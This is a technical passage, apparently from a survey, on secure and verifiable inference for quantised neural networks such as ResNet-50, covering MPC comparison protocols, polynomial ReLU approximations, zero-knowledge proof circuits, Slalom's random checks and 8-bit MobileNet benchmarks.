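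CrypTen uses 16 fractional bits, and 18 to 22 bits in total were enough to find the sign on the datasets tested. This made inference 2.49 times as fast on average for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on three datasets of small images, using two servers with A100 graphics processors and a 10 Gbit/s network. The speed-up was 2.03 times with both processors in one machine and a projected 2.64 times over a wide-area network.

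Maeng and Suh call this mode mathematically equivalent to the original, which is true only if every activation stays within the range. They choose k from the smallest and largest values in a validation set, so an unusual input can still produce an activation outside the range. The resulting error would be smaller than when the modulus itself overflows. With 22 bits, which cover values from −32 up to 32, an activation of 33 would become 0, and one of −33 would pass through ReLU unchanged.

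A second mode also discards low-order bits. Dropping the last m bits of each share separately can make the result one unit too low, so a positive number below 2^m may appear negative and become 0. This is more likely for smaller numbers. Networks usually tolerate losing their smallest activations.

HummingBird's search program selects which bits each group of layers keeps, within a limit on the total. With an average of 8 bits out of 64, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost 0.2 percentage points of its 92.78% accuracy and ran 4.41 times as fast as the original, compared with 2.24 times in the exact mode. Across all six combinations of network and dataset, the loss was between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points. Keeping the same bits in every layer lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

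At an average of 6 bits, preserving accuracy required fine-tuning, a short period of further training. ResNet-50's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 66.87% to 59.82% without fine-tuning and recovered to 66.47% with it. The method applies to any comparison, including those in max pooling, but none of the tests used max pooling or full-size ImageNet photographs.

Newer systems make comparisons more efficient in other ways. *SecONNds* uses a new comparison protocol with one-bit Beaver triples prepared in advance. Excluding that preparation, it computes ReLU 11 times as fast and max pooling 17 times as fast as earlier two-party systems. *Jaguar* shortens its comparisons by truncating early. This does not change the result of ReLU, because exact truncation rounds down and so keeps negative numbers negative.

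*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* uses function secret sharing, where each server evaluates a key prepared in advance. Comparing 63-bit numbers takes 63 successive steps on each server's own graphics processor, but a whole ReLU needs only three rounds of communication. The reported timings exclude key preparation. Since the number of steps depends on the bit length, HummingBird's shorter comparisons should help here too. *DeepShare* (2025) goes further by sharing ReLU decisions across channels and layers, but this changes what the network computes.

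### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Systems that use only homomorphic encryption usually replace ReLU with a polynomial, because the encryption supports additions and multiplications but not comparisons. For activations between −8 and 8, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error is

x²/16 + x/2 + 1/2.

It is off by at most 0.5 in that range, but at −16 it gives 8.5 instead of 0. ResNet-50 has 49 ReLU layers in sequence, so an error in one layer can push the activations of the next outside the range.

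A higher-degree polynomial reduces the approximation error. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) composes polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29 into one of degree over 11,000. Using this approximation to replace ReLU and max pooling in a pretrained ResNet-152, without retraining, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.31% to 77.52%. A pretrained ResNet-50 might lose a similar amount, though it has fewer layers for errors to build up in.

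Much simpler polynomials are accurate enough if the owner can train the network to use them. *Pacifo* uses a quadratic and trains the modified network to imitate the original, losing at most 0.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *PolyMPCNet* (2022) reports an all-polynomial network that is 0.78 points more accurate on ImageNet than its ResNet-18 baseline. This gain probably comes from the training or other changes to the network, since a polynomial has no obvious advantage over ReLU.

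*High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* (2023) reports 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet under encryption, and its networks include ResNet-50. It approximates GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, with polynomials and adds a training penalty that keeps their inputs within range. The result shows that encrypted networks can be accurate, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy an existing ReLU network would lose.

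*Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026) avoids retraining by choosing a quadratic that preserves the network's predictions rather than one that resembles ReLU. In a network with one hidden layer, the output scores depend linearly on the quadratic's coefficients, so for two classes, finding suitable coefficients amounts to separating two groups of points in a plane with a straight line. This no longer works in networks with several successive ReLU layers, such as ResNet-50.

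Polynomials can also reduce communication under secret sharing. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) tests a degree-4 polynomial for inputs between −7 and 7. Evaluating it takes four rounds with the standard method and two with a tree of multiplications. But MPC can also compute ReLU exactly, so the owner of a pretrained ResNet-50 can use a slower protocol to avoid the approximation.

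### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

For an input x, a convolution with weights W and bias b computes xW + b. Batch normalisation then gives

γ(xW + b − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the channel's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned parameters. Multiplying this out gives

x·(γW/σ) + γ(b − μ)/σ + β.

A convolution followed by batch normalisation is equivalent to a single convolution with weights W′ = γW/σ and bias b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The model owner can compute both before quantising the network, so batch normalisation needs no separate step.

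Suppose γ = 0.8, σ = 0.4, μ = 0.3, β = 0.1 and b = 0. Folding doubles the weights, so 0.0371 becomes 0.0742, and the new bias is −0.5. If the original convolution gives 1.1289, batch normalisation turns this into 0.8 × 0.8289 / 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.7578. The folded convolution computes the same result directly as 2 × 1.1289 − 0.5 = 1.7578. In ResNet-50, folding saves about 10.6 million secure multiplications per image, along with their truncations.

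Folding can make the weights harder to quantise, because the factor γ/σ differs between channels. If the weights of two channels both run from −0.5 to 0.5 and their factors are 0.1 and 10, the folded weights run from −0.05 to 0.05 and from −5 to 5. With 8-bit quantisation and a per-tensor scale, the first channel's weights can then take only three integer values. In fixed point, weights that shrink tenfold lose about 3.3 bits of precision.

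Fewer bits make the problem worse. *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers* (2019) reports that training a 4-bit MobileNetV1, a compact image classifier, collapsed when batch normalisation was folded into weights that shared one scale per layer. The paper fixes this by giving each channel its own scale and applying batch normalisation to the integer result of the convolution. In a secure protocol that uses affine quantisation, the owner can include γ/σ in each channel's factor M and leave the weights unchanged.

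Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Normalization-Free Fully Integer Quantized Neural Networks via Progressive Tandem Learning*, argue that folding rarely preserves the full benefit of batch normalisation in low-bit networks. They train a network without batch normalisation to match a pretrained network layer by layer. Their ImageNet test used AlexNet, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works on deep residual networks.

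During quantisation-aware training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, so the folded weights vary from batch to batch even when W stays the same. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* recommends using long-term averages to scale the weights before rounding, then later in training replacing the batch values with those averages entirely.

### Adding two branches

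In fixed point, the two inputs of a residual addition have the same scale, so each server adds its own shares. This requires no communication or rounding, though the sum may need one more bit than its inputs.

When arrays have separate scales, their integers are in different units. Jacob and colleagues convert one branch to the other's scale, add the two, and convert the sum to the output's scale. In the following example, the exact sum is 3.714.

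| | Scale | Zero-point | Real value | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.02 | 128 | 1.127 | 184 |
| Shortcut | 0.03 | 0 | 2.587 | 86 |
| Output | 0.035 | 0 | 3.675 | 105 |

Subtracting the zero-point from 184 leaves 56. Converting this to the shortcut's scale gives 56 × 0.02 / 0.03 = 37.33, which rounds to 37. Adding 86 gives 123, which rescales to 123 × 0.03 / 0.035 = 105.43 and rounds to 105. This represents 3.675, an error of 0.039.

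A protocol with a wide modulus can avoid the first rounding by converting both branches to the output scale and adding them before truncating. This gives 32 + 73.71 = 105.71, which rounds to 106 and represents 3.71. The owner could also give all three arrays the same scale, but then the array with the widest range would determine the step for the others. Jacob and colleagues use a shared scale for concatenation, which DenseNet uses instead of addition, because arrays with the same scale can be joined without arithmetic.

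Rescaling after the addition takes about 5.5 million truncations across the sixteen blocks. The convolutions already take 10.6 million, so this increases the total by about half.

### Clamping and ReLU6

In affine quantisation, the protocol clamps results to the range from 0 to 255, which can replace a separate activation function. If the zero-point is 0, raising negative integers to 0 is the same as applying ReLU. If, in addition, the scale is 6/255, the integer 255 represents 6, so clamping applies ReLU6, which limits values to between 0 and 6.

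However, clamping needs two comparisons per value, one for each limit. *Crypto-Oriented Neural Architecture Design* (2019) counts the same two sign tests for a separate ReLU6 and estimates that it uses twice the resources of ReLU. An affine ResNet-50 that clamps every convolution output and residual sum needs about 32 million comparisons, compared with 9.1 million for the ReLUs in fixed point. Leaving values unclamped until after the residual addition reduces this to about 18 million, but the modulus must then accommodate a wider range of values.

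ReLU6's advantage for accuracy is that its range is known in advance. Jacob and colleagues trained Inception v3 with each function and simulated 8-bit rounding. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 75.4% with ReLU6 and from 78.3% to 74.2% with ReLU. A pretrained ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so capping its activations at 6 would clip any larger ones it relies on.

### Dividing by 49

At the end of ResNet-50, average pooling reduces each 7 × 7 grid to one number. Each server adds its own shares of the 49 values. The servers then multiply the sum by 1/49, which they must first round to a fixed-point number.

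| Fractional bits | Integer for 1/49 | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −23% |
| 8 | 5 | −4.3% |
| 10 | 21 | +0.49% |
| 12 | 84 | +0.49% |
| 15 | 669 | +0.04% |
| 20 | 21,400 | +0.002% |

The reciprocal of a power of two is exact, so when the servers divide the sum of a 4 × 4 grid by 16, the only error is the rounding from truncation.

The 0.49% error at 12 bits hardly affects predictions, because it changes all 2,048 averages by the same factor. The fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages plus a bias. The error scales every weighted sum equally but leaves the biases unchanged, so it can change the order of the classes only if two scores are very close.

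The table also shows that 12 fractional bits are no more accurate than 10 here, because 84/4,096 equals 21/1,024. Harth-Kitzerow and Carle's adjustment to average pooling drops such unnecessary bits. Multiplying by 21 instead of 84 makes the number to be truncated a quarter as large, so local truncation fails a quarter as often.

Dalskov and colleagues approximate the division in average pooling with Goldschmidt's algorithm, which uses repeated multiplications. Affine quantisation makes this division unnecessary. The sum of 49 integers with scale m represents the average with scale m/49, and the owner can include the factor 1/49 in the scale of the next layer. The sums take up to 14 bits instead of 8, but the wide modulus can usually hold them.

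### Revealing only the class

Classifiers usually end with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. A secure protocol would need an exponential for each class and a division by a secret number, both of which take far more work than a comparison. The class with the highest score is also the most probable, so Dalskov and colleagues skip softmax and reveal only the position of the highest score. For ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes, finding it takes 999 comparisons in ten successive stages.

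Hiding the scores also protects the model, since the client can learn more about it from the full list than from the class alone. If the client needs probabilities, the servers can send it the scores, and it can compute softmax locally. Another option is to replace the exponential in softmax with a simpler function, such as the square, but this can change the prediction because squaring would rank a score of −3 above 2.

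## Prime fields in proofs and checked outsourcing

A provider who proves an inference in zero knowledge can truncate numbers and find their signs directly, but must convince the customer that every step was correct. To do this, the provider expresses the quantised network as equations over a prime field. *Slalom* also uses a prime field, but replaces the proof with a quick random test inside a secure chip.

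### A layer as a set of equations

The provider first publishes a commitment to the quantised weights. This short string reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from changing them later. For each input, the provider runs the network on integers, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that the committed numbers satisfy a fixed list of equations.

In a common format called R1CS, every equation has the form A × B = C, where A, B and C are sums of hidden numbers, each multiplied by a public constant. To prove that y = x₁³ + x₂², the provider introduces two intermediate values, t₁ and t₂, and proves that t₁ = x₁·x₁, t₂ = t₁·x₁ and y − t₂ = x₂·x₂. The addition needs no separate equation because the third equation includes it.

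If both the weights and the activations are hidden, a dot product needs one equation per multiplication, which adds up to about four billion for ResNet-50. If the weights are public, they are constants, so the dot product becomes a sum that needs no equations. *Bionetta* uses public weights, which reduce the number of equations for its version of ResNet-18 from 37.9 million to 1.2 million and the proving time from an estimated 270 seconds to 14. It hides the input instead of the model, so it suits a different purpose from the other systems. For example, a phone owner can prove, without showing anyone a photo, that a public face-recognition network accepted it.

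Systems that hide the weights usually prove each matrix multiplication as a whole. They combine the rows and columns using random factors and check one short equation, which would almost certainly fail if the product were wrong.

### Quotients, remainders and range checks

To truncate a hidden number x by f bits, the provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and proves that

x = q·2^f + r,

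with r between 0 and 2^f − 1 and q within an agreed range. A proof that a hidden number lies within a given interval is called a range check.

The product 1,139,392 from the fixed-point example has to lose 12 fractional bits. The provider supplies q = 278 and r = 704, because 278 × 4,096 + 704 = 1,139,392. For −1,139,392, the only valid pair is q = −279 and r = 3,392, because the remainder cannot be negative. The method therefore always rounds down, unless the provider first adds half a unit (here 2,048).

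The equation alone does not limit the size of q. Suppose p = 257 and the provider must divide 75 by 16. The correct answer is q = 4 and r = 11. Without range checks, the provider could claim q = 9 and r = 188, since 9 × 16 + 188 = 332, which equals 75 modulo 257.

Checking only the remainder still lets a dishonest provider cheat. The provider can choose r = 10, which is in range, and multiply 75 − 10 = 65 by the inverse of 16 to get q = 245. The check passes because 245 × 16 + 10 = 3,930, which again wraps to 75. But 245 represents −12, so the next ReLU would output 0 instead of 4. With f = 12 there are 4,096 possible remainders, each with its own quotient. Only one quotient is correct, and about half of the others count as negative. The provider could therefore set any activation in the network to 0 and still produce a proof that passes verification.

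The range for q must also be narrow enough that only one pair (q, r) fits each x. If q can take L consecutive values, then q·2^f + r can take L·2^f consecutive values, which are all different modulo p as long as L·2^f is at most p. In the example, L can be at most 16.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for scales that are not powers of two. To multiply x by a fraction a/b, the provider proves that a·x = b·q + r, with r between 0 and b − 1. Converting the integer 56 from a scale of 0.02 to one of 0.03 means multiplying it by 2/3, and 2 × 56 = 3 × 37 + 1, so the result, q, is 37. For this step the protocol lists a range check only on the remainder, r. Another part of the proof, such as a later table lookup that accepts only numbers of the expected size, must limit q.

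### Lookup tables and ReLU

In the simplest range check, the provider writes the number in binary and commits to each digit b. It then proves that each digit satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1, and that the digits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the number. A 12-bit remainder needs 12 equations of the form b(1 − b) = 0.

A lookup argument is usually more efficient. It proves that every number in a hidden list appears in a public table, such as the integers from 0 to 4,095. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the hidden list is 3, 1, 3. The provider states, also in hidden form, how often each table entry occurs, and proves that

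1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3) = 1/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 3).

The left side has one term per list entry, and the right side has one term per table entry that occurs. If the list contained a 7, the left side would include 1/(X + 7), which no combination of table entries can match. Testing the equation at one random X is enough. For a list of n numbers and a table of d entries, a false list passes with probability at most (n + d)/p.

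For ReLU, the table contains pairs of inputs and outputs. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) puts non-linear functions and rescaling into such tables and combines the two where possible, so a single lookup can replace both the range checks and a separate ReLU. The table must then contain every possible sum before truncation. If the sums have 20 fractional bits and lie between −64 and 64, that is 134 million entries. ZKTorch uses a lookup method whose proving time does not depend on the size of the table. A sum that overflows the table's range has no matching pair, so the provider fails to complete the proof instead of returning a wrong answer.

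*Bionetta* computes ReLU from the binary digits of its input. The top digit gives the sign, and dropping the last f digits truncates the number without adding equations. This truncation at each ReLU brings the number of fractional bits back down, which is how *Bionetta* handles overflow in deep networks. Separate truncations are rarely necessary.

In a prime field, some numbers can be written in binary in more than one way. With p = 9,967, numbers have 14 binary digits, which can represent values up to 16,383. The digits of 6 and the digits of 9,973 both represent 6 modulo p, but the top digit of 9,973 is 1, which marks a negative number. A dishonest provider could use the digits of 9,973 to turn 6 into 0, so the circuit must also check that the digits represent a number below p.

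In a 254-bit field, each ReLU takes 255 equations. An extension of the proof system lets *Bionetta* split the digits into chunks of w bits and look up each chunk in a table. For L ReLUs, this takes roughly

2^(w+1) + 254·L/w + 4L

equations. Larger chunks need fewer lookups but a bigger table. By this formula, the 9.1 million ReLUs of ResNet-50 would need about 150 million equations with chunks of 22 bits, compared with 2.3 billion without lookups.

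### Large fields and small ones

The main alternative to a large field such as BN254 is a 31-bit field such as BabyBear, whose prime is 2^31 − 2^27 + 1. A BN254 number fills four 64-bit words, so multiplying two such numbers by the usual method takes at least 16 word multiplications, plus a reduction modulo p. A BabyBear number fits in one 32-bit word, and a processor can multiply several pairs at once.

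The main advantage of BN254 is small proofs. Its elliptic curve allows very compact commitments, and a *Bionetta* proof is 0.88 KB for every network tested. Systems over small fields usually build their commitments from hash functions, which makes the proofs larger.

A large field also makes random checks more reliable. If a proof looks up 9.1 million numbers in a table of 4.2 million entries, a false list would pass with a probability of about 10^(−69) in BN254. In BabyBear the bound is 0.7%, which is far too high if a provider can keep trying. Small-field systems therefore draw the random number from an extension field, where each element consists of several BabyBear numbers. With four numbers per element, there are about 2^124 possible values. The weights and activations remain ordinary 31-bit numbers.

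The smaller field limits the network's precision. With 12 fractional bits in both weights and activations, a sum in BabyBear must stay below 60 in magnitude, and with 10 it must stay below 960. The provider has to truncate after every layer. A sum that wraps around can match a valid table entry, so lookups alone no longer reliably expose overflow. The provider must also prove that the inputs to each sum are small enough to prevent wrapping.

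### From SafetyNets to Bionetta

SafetyNets, from 2017, avoided range checks by replacing ReLU with squaring, so that the whole network used only additions and multiplications. It proved that the output was correct but did not hide the client's input from the server. Three systems from 2021 handled ordinary quantised networks. ZEN adapted the affine scheme of Jacob and colleagues to reduce the number of equations, and zkCNN introduced a fast protocol for proving convolutions. Mystique converted numbers between fixed and floating point inside a proof, so it could use floating point for functions that are difficult in fixed point. Its proof for ResNet-50 is 1.27 GB, according to Chen and colleagues.

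In *Bionetta*'s benchmarks, zkCNN took 4.1 seconds to produce a 42.6 KB proof for a reduced version of VGG-11, an image classifier, and *Bionetta* took 7.7 seconds to produce a 0.88 KB proof. Verification took 1.45 seconds for zkCNN and 0.02 seconds for *Bionetta*. The comparison is not entirely fair to zkCNN, which can hide the weights. zkCNN did not support all the operations in ResNet-18, which *Bionetta* proved in 13.6 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro.

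*Bionetta* measured numerical error by running each network on 100,000 random inputs and comparing the outputs with those of TensorFlow, an ordinary machine-learning library.

| Fractional bits | Largest relative error |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.52% |
| 30 | 0.0037% |
| 45 | 0.0002% |
| 60 | 0.00009% |

If rounding in the proof were the only source of error, 15 more bits would reduce the error about 33,000-fold, but the first such increase reduces it 140-fold and the last only twofold. At high precision, the remaining difference probably comes largely from TensorFlow's 32-bit floating-point rounding, so there is little point in using 60 bits. The inputs were random numbers rather than labelled images, so the test does not measure how many predictions change.

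### ResNet-50 in ZKTorch

ZKTorch can prove every model in the edge category of MLPerf Inference v4.1, a standard benchmark suite. It translates a network into about 20 kinds of basic operations, each with its own proof method, then merges proofs of the same kind. For a convolution, it performs one matrix multiplication for each position in the filter and adds the results. The additions take almost no extra computation, because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum.

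Chen and colleagues use BN254 with 10 bits of quantisation, or 12 for the language model GPT-J. These are probably fractional bits, since the paper follows an earlier system that multiplies every number by a common factor. The next table compares the accuracy of the quantised models with the MLPerf reference. It also includes RNN-T, a speech recogniser from the previous version of MLPerf.

| Model | Measure | Reference | ZKTorch | Proving time | Proof size |
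|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.456% | 76.038% | 1.7 hours | 85 KB |
| RetinaNet | Mean average precision | 0.3757 | 0.3753 | 14.7 hours | 99 KB |
| 3D-UNet | Mean accuracy | 86.17% | 86.18% | 158 hours | 1.4 MB |
| RNN-T | Word error rate | 7.45% | 7.49% | 19 seconds | 59 KB |
| BERT | F1 score | 90.874% | 90.104% | 15 minutes | 4.9 MB |
| GPT-J | ROUGE-1 | 42.99 | 43.47 | 23 minutes | 6.5 MB |

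The proving times for BERT and GPT-J cover only one and two tokens, whereas ResNet-50 processes a full 224 × 224 photograph. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator in the same suite, has a proving time but no quality score.

ResNet-50 loses 0.42 percentage points. The paper does not give the number of test images, but both percentages match whole numbers of correct predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 38,019 and 38,228. Proving 50,000 predictions one after another would take about ten years, so the accuracy must have been measured by running the integer arithmetic without proofs. This is legitimate because the proof does not change the output. GPT-J scores higher than its reference, which rounding is unlikely to have caused. Differences of about half a point may therefore partly reflect other changes, such as a different selection of test data or software.

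Proving a single ResNet-50 prediction took 6,270 seconds on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory, and verifying it took 63 seconds. Without the compiler that reorganises the network, proving took 30,351 seconds and the proof was 200 MB instead of 85 KB. Verification can also be slow for large inputs, taking four hours for 3D-UNet, which analyses three-dimensional medical scans.

### Random checks in Slalom

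*Slalom* avoids most of this work by relying on trusted hardware. It runs the network in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor signs a statement that lets a remote client check which program is running. Because enclaves are slow, the program sends every convolution and fully connected layer to an ordinary graphics processor, which may return wrong results. The enclave computes ReLU, pooling and rescaling itself, so it needs no range checks.

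To verify the graphics processor's work, the enclave uses a test that Freivalds published in 1977. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs and the weights

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Input 3 | 4 | 5 |

For the input (1, 2, 3), the correct output is (14, 22). Before any input arrives, the enclave draws two secret random numbers, say 5 and 7, and uses them to combine the two columns of weights into one, (17, 21, 55). When the graphics processor returns (14, 22), the enclave computes 14 × 5 + 22 × 7 = 224 and checks that it matches 1 × 17 + 2 × 21 + 3 × 55 = 224. A wrong answer of (14, 23) would give 231 and fail. The wrong answer (21, 17) would pass, but the graphics processor could find it only by guessing, since it does not have access to the secret numbers.

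The test takes one multiplication per input and one per output. For one of ResNet-50's last 3 × 3 convolutions, with 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, that is about 50,000 multiplications instead of 116 million.

Such a test needs exact arithmetic. In floating point, the two sides would differ slightly even for an honestly computed result, because rounding depends on the order of operations. *Slalom* therefore quantises to 8 fractional bits and works modulo the prime 2^24 − 3, or 16,777,213. Keeping the prime below 2^24 lets the graphics processor use its fast floating-point routines, because 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer up to that size exactly. Sums before rescaling must stay below 128 in real value. The networks tested, VGG-16, MobileNet and variants of ResNet, stayed within the limits and lost less than 0.5% accuracy.

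If the enclave draws its secret random numbers from the whole field, a wrong result has at most a 1 in 16.8 million chance of passing one test. The enclave can reuse these numbers for other layers and inputs, but the bound then grows with the number of tests. Over a million images with 50 layers each, a single test per layer would give no useful guarantee. Repeating each test with a second set of random numbers lowers the bound for all million images to about 1 in 5 million.

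The same field also lets the enclave hide the client's input from the graphics processor. The enclave adds a random number r to each activation modulo p and sends only the masked values. Since the layer is linear, its output for x + r is its output for x plus its output for r. The enclave has computed the output for r in advance and subtracts it. Each mask can be used only once. Masked activations can be as large as p even if the originals were small, so their products no longer fit into 24 bits, and *Slalom* uses 64-bit floating point for them instead.

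Compared with running everything in the enclave, *Slalom* processed 6 to 20 times as many images when it only verified the results, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also masked the inputs, not counting the computation done in advance. *Slalom* estimates that SafetyNets reaches at most 1/200 of the enclave's speed. With *Slalom*, however, the client must trust the chip, and by 2018 researchers had already found several ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. The server also learns the model, because its graphics processor needs the weights.

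### What a proof about a quantised model covers

A valid proof shows that the committed integers, combined and rounded by the agreed rules, produced the output. It does not involve the floating-point model. If Chen and colleagues used the full validation set, their quantised ResNet-50 misclassifies at least 209 images that the original classifies correctly, and a provider could produce a valid proof for each of those wrong answers. A provider could also advertise the floating-point model's accuracy, commit to a much cruder quantised version, and produce valid proofs for all its predictions.

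The same limitation applies to more ambitious proofs. Zhong and colleagues prove that a network is robust around a given input, meaning that no sufficiently small change to the input alters the predicted class. In their system, PANDA, the provider runs CROWN, a known method that calculates upper and lower limits for every value in the network, and proves that it ran CROWN correctly. Proofs for the largest networks, which have 2.9 million parameters, take up to six minutes.

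CROWN's guarantee assumes exact real numbers, but PANDA rounds to 14 bits in most tests. This rounding could make the calculated limits slightly too narrow, so Zhong and colleagues have not established that their proof guarantees the robustness of the quantised model. They state that the proof covers the quantised constraints and does not guarantee that the floating-point model is robust.

In their tests, the final limits differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% at 14 bits and 12.6% at 8 bits, and PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed. But they tested only inputs for which CROWN had already confirmed robustness, so the experiment could not reveal the dangerous errors, in which PANDA accepts a claim that CROWN would reject. Azkaban, another system from 2026, addresses this problem by tracking an interval around each rounded number, so that its conclusions remain valid despite the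 rounding. According to Zhong and colleagues, its proofs are slower and much larger.

### Proofs of accuracy

A customer can ask the provider to prove the quantised model's accuracy. The provider commits to the model's integer parameters, runs the model on a labelled test set, and proves how many predictions were right. This measures the accuracy of the model that will serve customers, including any loss from quantisation, so the customer no longer needs the floating-point baseline.

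Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found a gap in this approach that is unrelated to rounding. The proof covers only the images in the test set, so a provider who knows them before committing can prepare a model that does well on those images and badly on others. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with a valid proof and more than 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on new data from the same source. In some experiments, knowing part of the test set was enough. Statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reliably expose the manipulation.

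Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six papers give too little detail about the audit for a firm verdict, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The ImageNet validation set is also public, so a certified ImageNet score for ResNet-50 would offer little protection against a dishonest provider.

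The remedy is to test on data independent of the model. The provider must commit to the model before the auditor draws new test data, and nobody should reuse that data once a provider has seen it. This is slow for large networks. At ZKTorch's speed, proving ResNet-50's predictions on 1,000 new photographs one at a time would take 73 days. The measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to expose a model that scores 30% but six times as large as ResNet-50's accuracy loss from quantisation.

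## Eight bits and fewer

Plain fixed point usually uses 12 or more fractional bits for every number, while phones run image classifiers on 8-bit integers and some networks use one bit per weight. Whether a secure system benefits from such narrow numbers depends mostly on how it multiplies them.

### When narrow numbers pay

Narrow weights bring little benefit with three semi-honest servers. When Dalskov and colleagues timed 100,000 dot products in this setting, increasing the length of each from 256 to 1,024 terms raised the time only from 0.27 to 0.36 seconds and left communication at 0.31 GB, because each server multiplies and adds its own shares and then sends one number per result. That number is as wide as the modulus, however small the secrets are, so narrow weights reduce communication only if they allow a smaller modulus. Long sums limit how small the modulus can be.

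Two-party protocols based on oblivious transfer gain much more, because their communication grows with the product of the weight and activation widths. Narrowing both from 37 bits to 8 reduces that product from 1,369 to 64. Garbled circuits, which compute on encrypted bits, gain similarly because the work for a multiplication grows with the square of the width.

Homomorphic encryption gains less from narrow numbers, since its ciphertexts are wide whatever they contain. Zeng and colleagues add that no suitable prime exists for messages as narrow as 4 bits. Packing several small numbers into one ciphertext slot can recover part of the saving.

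### Sixteen MobileNets from TensorFlow

The study by Dalskov and colleagues is the main test of ordinary 8-bit models under MPC. They ran 16 pretrained MobileNets from TensorFlow's public collection without changing or retraining them. MobileNet is a 28-layer image classifier designed for phones. It comes in several widths, which set the number of channels, and accepts images of several sizes. They computed over a 72-bit ring or a 128-bit prime field.

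The next table gives the seconds per image for four of the models, in the ring with probabilistic truncation. The three-server protocols tolerate one corrupt server (an honest majority), while the two-server protocols protect each server even if the other is corrupt.

| Width, image size | Top-1 accuracy | Three servers, semi-honest | Three servers, one may cheat | Two servers, semi-honest | Two servers, one may cheat |
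|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 128 | 39.5% | 0.2 | 5.3 | 140 | 1,265 |
| 0.5, 160 | 57.2% | 0.6 | 17.7 | 473 | 4,332 |
| 0.75, 192 | 66.1% | 1.6 | 40.5 | 1,101 | 10,053 |
| 1.0, 224 | 70.0% | 3.5 | 76.9 | 2,147 | 19,692 |

The number of servers affects the running time more than anything else. The most accurate model takes 3.5 seconds with three semi-honest servers, 36 minutes with two, and five and a half hours with two when one may cheat. These times include preparing random numbers such as Beaver triples, which is most of the work with two servers. The machines were next to each other on a 10 Gbit/s network, and a slower connection would widen the gap.

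The ring's advantage also depends on the setting. With three semi-honest servers, the largest model took 42.5 seconds in the prime field, twelve times as long as in the ring. With two servers, the field was slightly faster than the ring, at 1,792 seconds.

Exact truncation raised the time for three semi-honest servers in the ring from 3.5 to 13.1 seconds. With two servers, it raised the time by only 37%, because multiplications already take most of the time there.

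The accuracies are TensorFlow's published figures for the quantised models. Exact truncation reproduces the ordinary 8-bit computation, so these figures should hold for it. Dalskov and colleagues expected probabilistic truncation to have little effect but did not check, and it lowered the accuracy of Bittner and colleagues' 8-bit speech classifier by six percentage points. Nobody has shown that the 3.5-second version reaches 70.0% accuracy.

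A comparison in the same paper is evidence against using 8 bits in this setting. Dalskov and colleagues also ran the fixed-point ResNet-50 of Kumar and colleagues in their own software, with three semi-honest servers. It took 4.7 seconds and 3.8 GB, compared with 26.9 seconds and 6.9 GB in the original system. ResNet-50 took only a third longer than the largest MobileNet, although it needs about seven times as many multiplications, and it is several points more accurate.

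Comparisons probably explain most of this. The MobileNet has about five million values to clamp, and each takes two comparisons, so the total is close to that for ReLU and max pooling in a fixed-point ResNet-50. The affine scheme also has to multiply by secret scales and shift by secret distances. With three semi-honest servers, then, the main benefit of 8-bit models is that the owner can export one from standard software and run it unchanged.

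### Why MobileNet suffers more than ResNet-50

ResNet-50 hardly needs retraining at 8 bits. In Wu and colleagues' tests, post-training quantisation with the best calibration lowered its accuracy by only 0.11 points. EfficientNet-B0, which shares MobileNet's main building block, lost almost five points.

That building block is the depthwise convolution. An ordinary convolution computes each output from all the input channels, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels adds up 576 products. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately and adds up only nine products per output. A second convolution with 1 × 1 filters then mixes the channels.

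When a whole tensor shares one scale, channels with small weights can use only a few distinct integers, especially after batch normalisation is folded into the weights. In a depthwise layer, each output depends on only nine of these coarse weights. This would explain why EfficientNet-B0 became unusable with per-tensor weight scales but lost almost no accuracy with per-channel ones. The MobileNets in the MPC study use per-tensor scales.

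Two further differences probably help ResNet-50. It has about six times as many weights as the largest of these MobileNets, so rounding some of them badly does less harm. Its shortcuts also carry values around the convolutions, whereas in the first version of MobileNet every value passes through every layer and is rounded each time.

### Training a network to tolerate rounding

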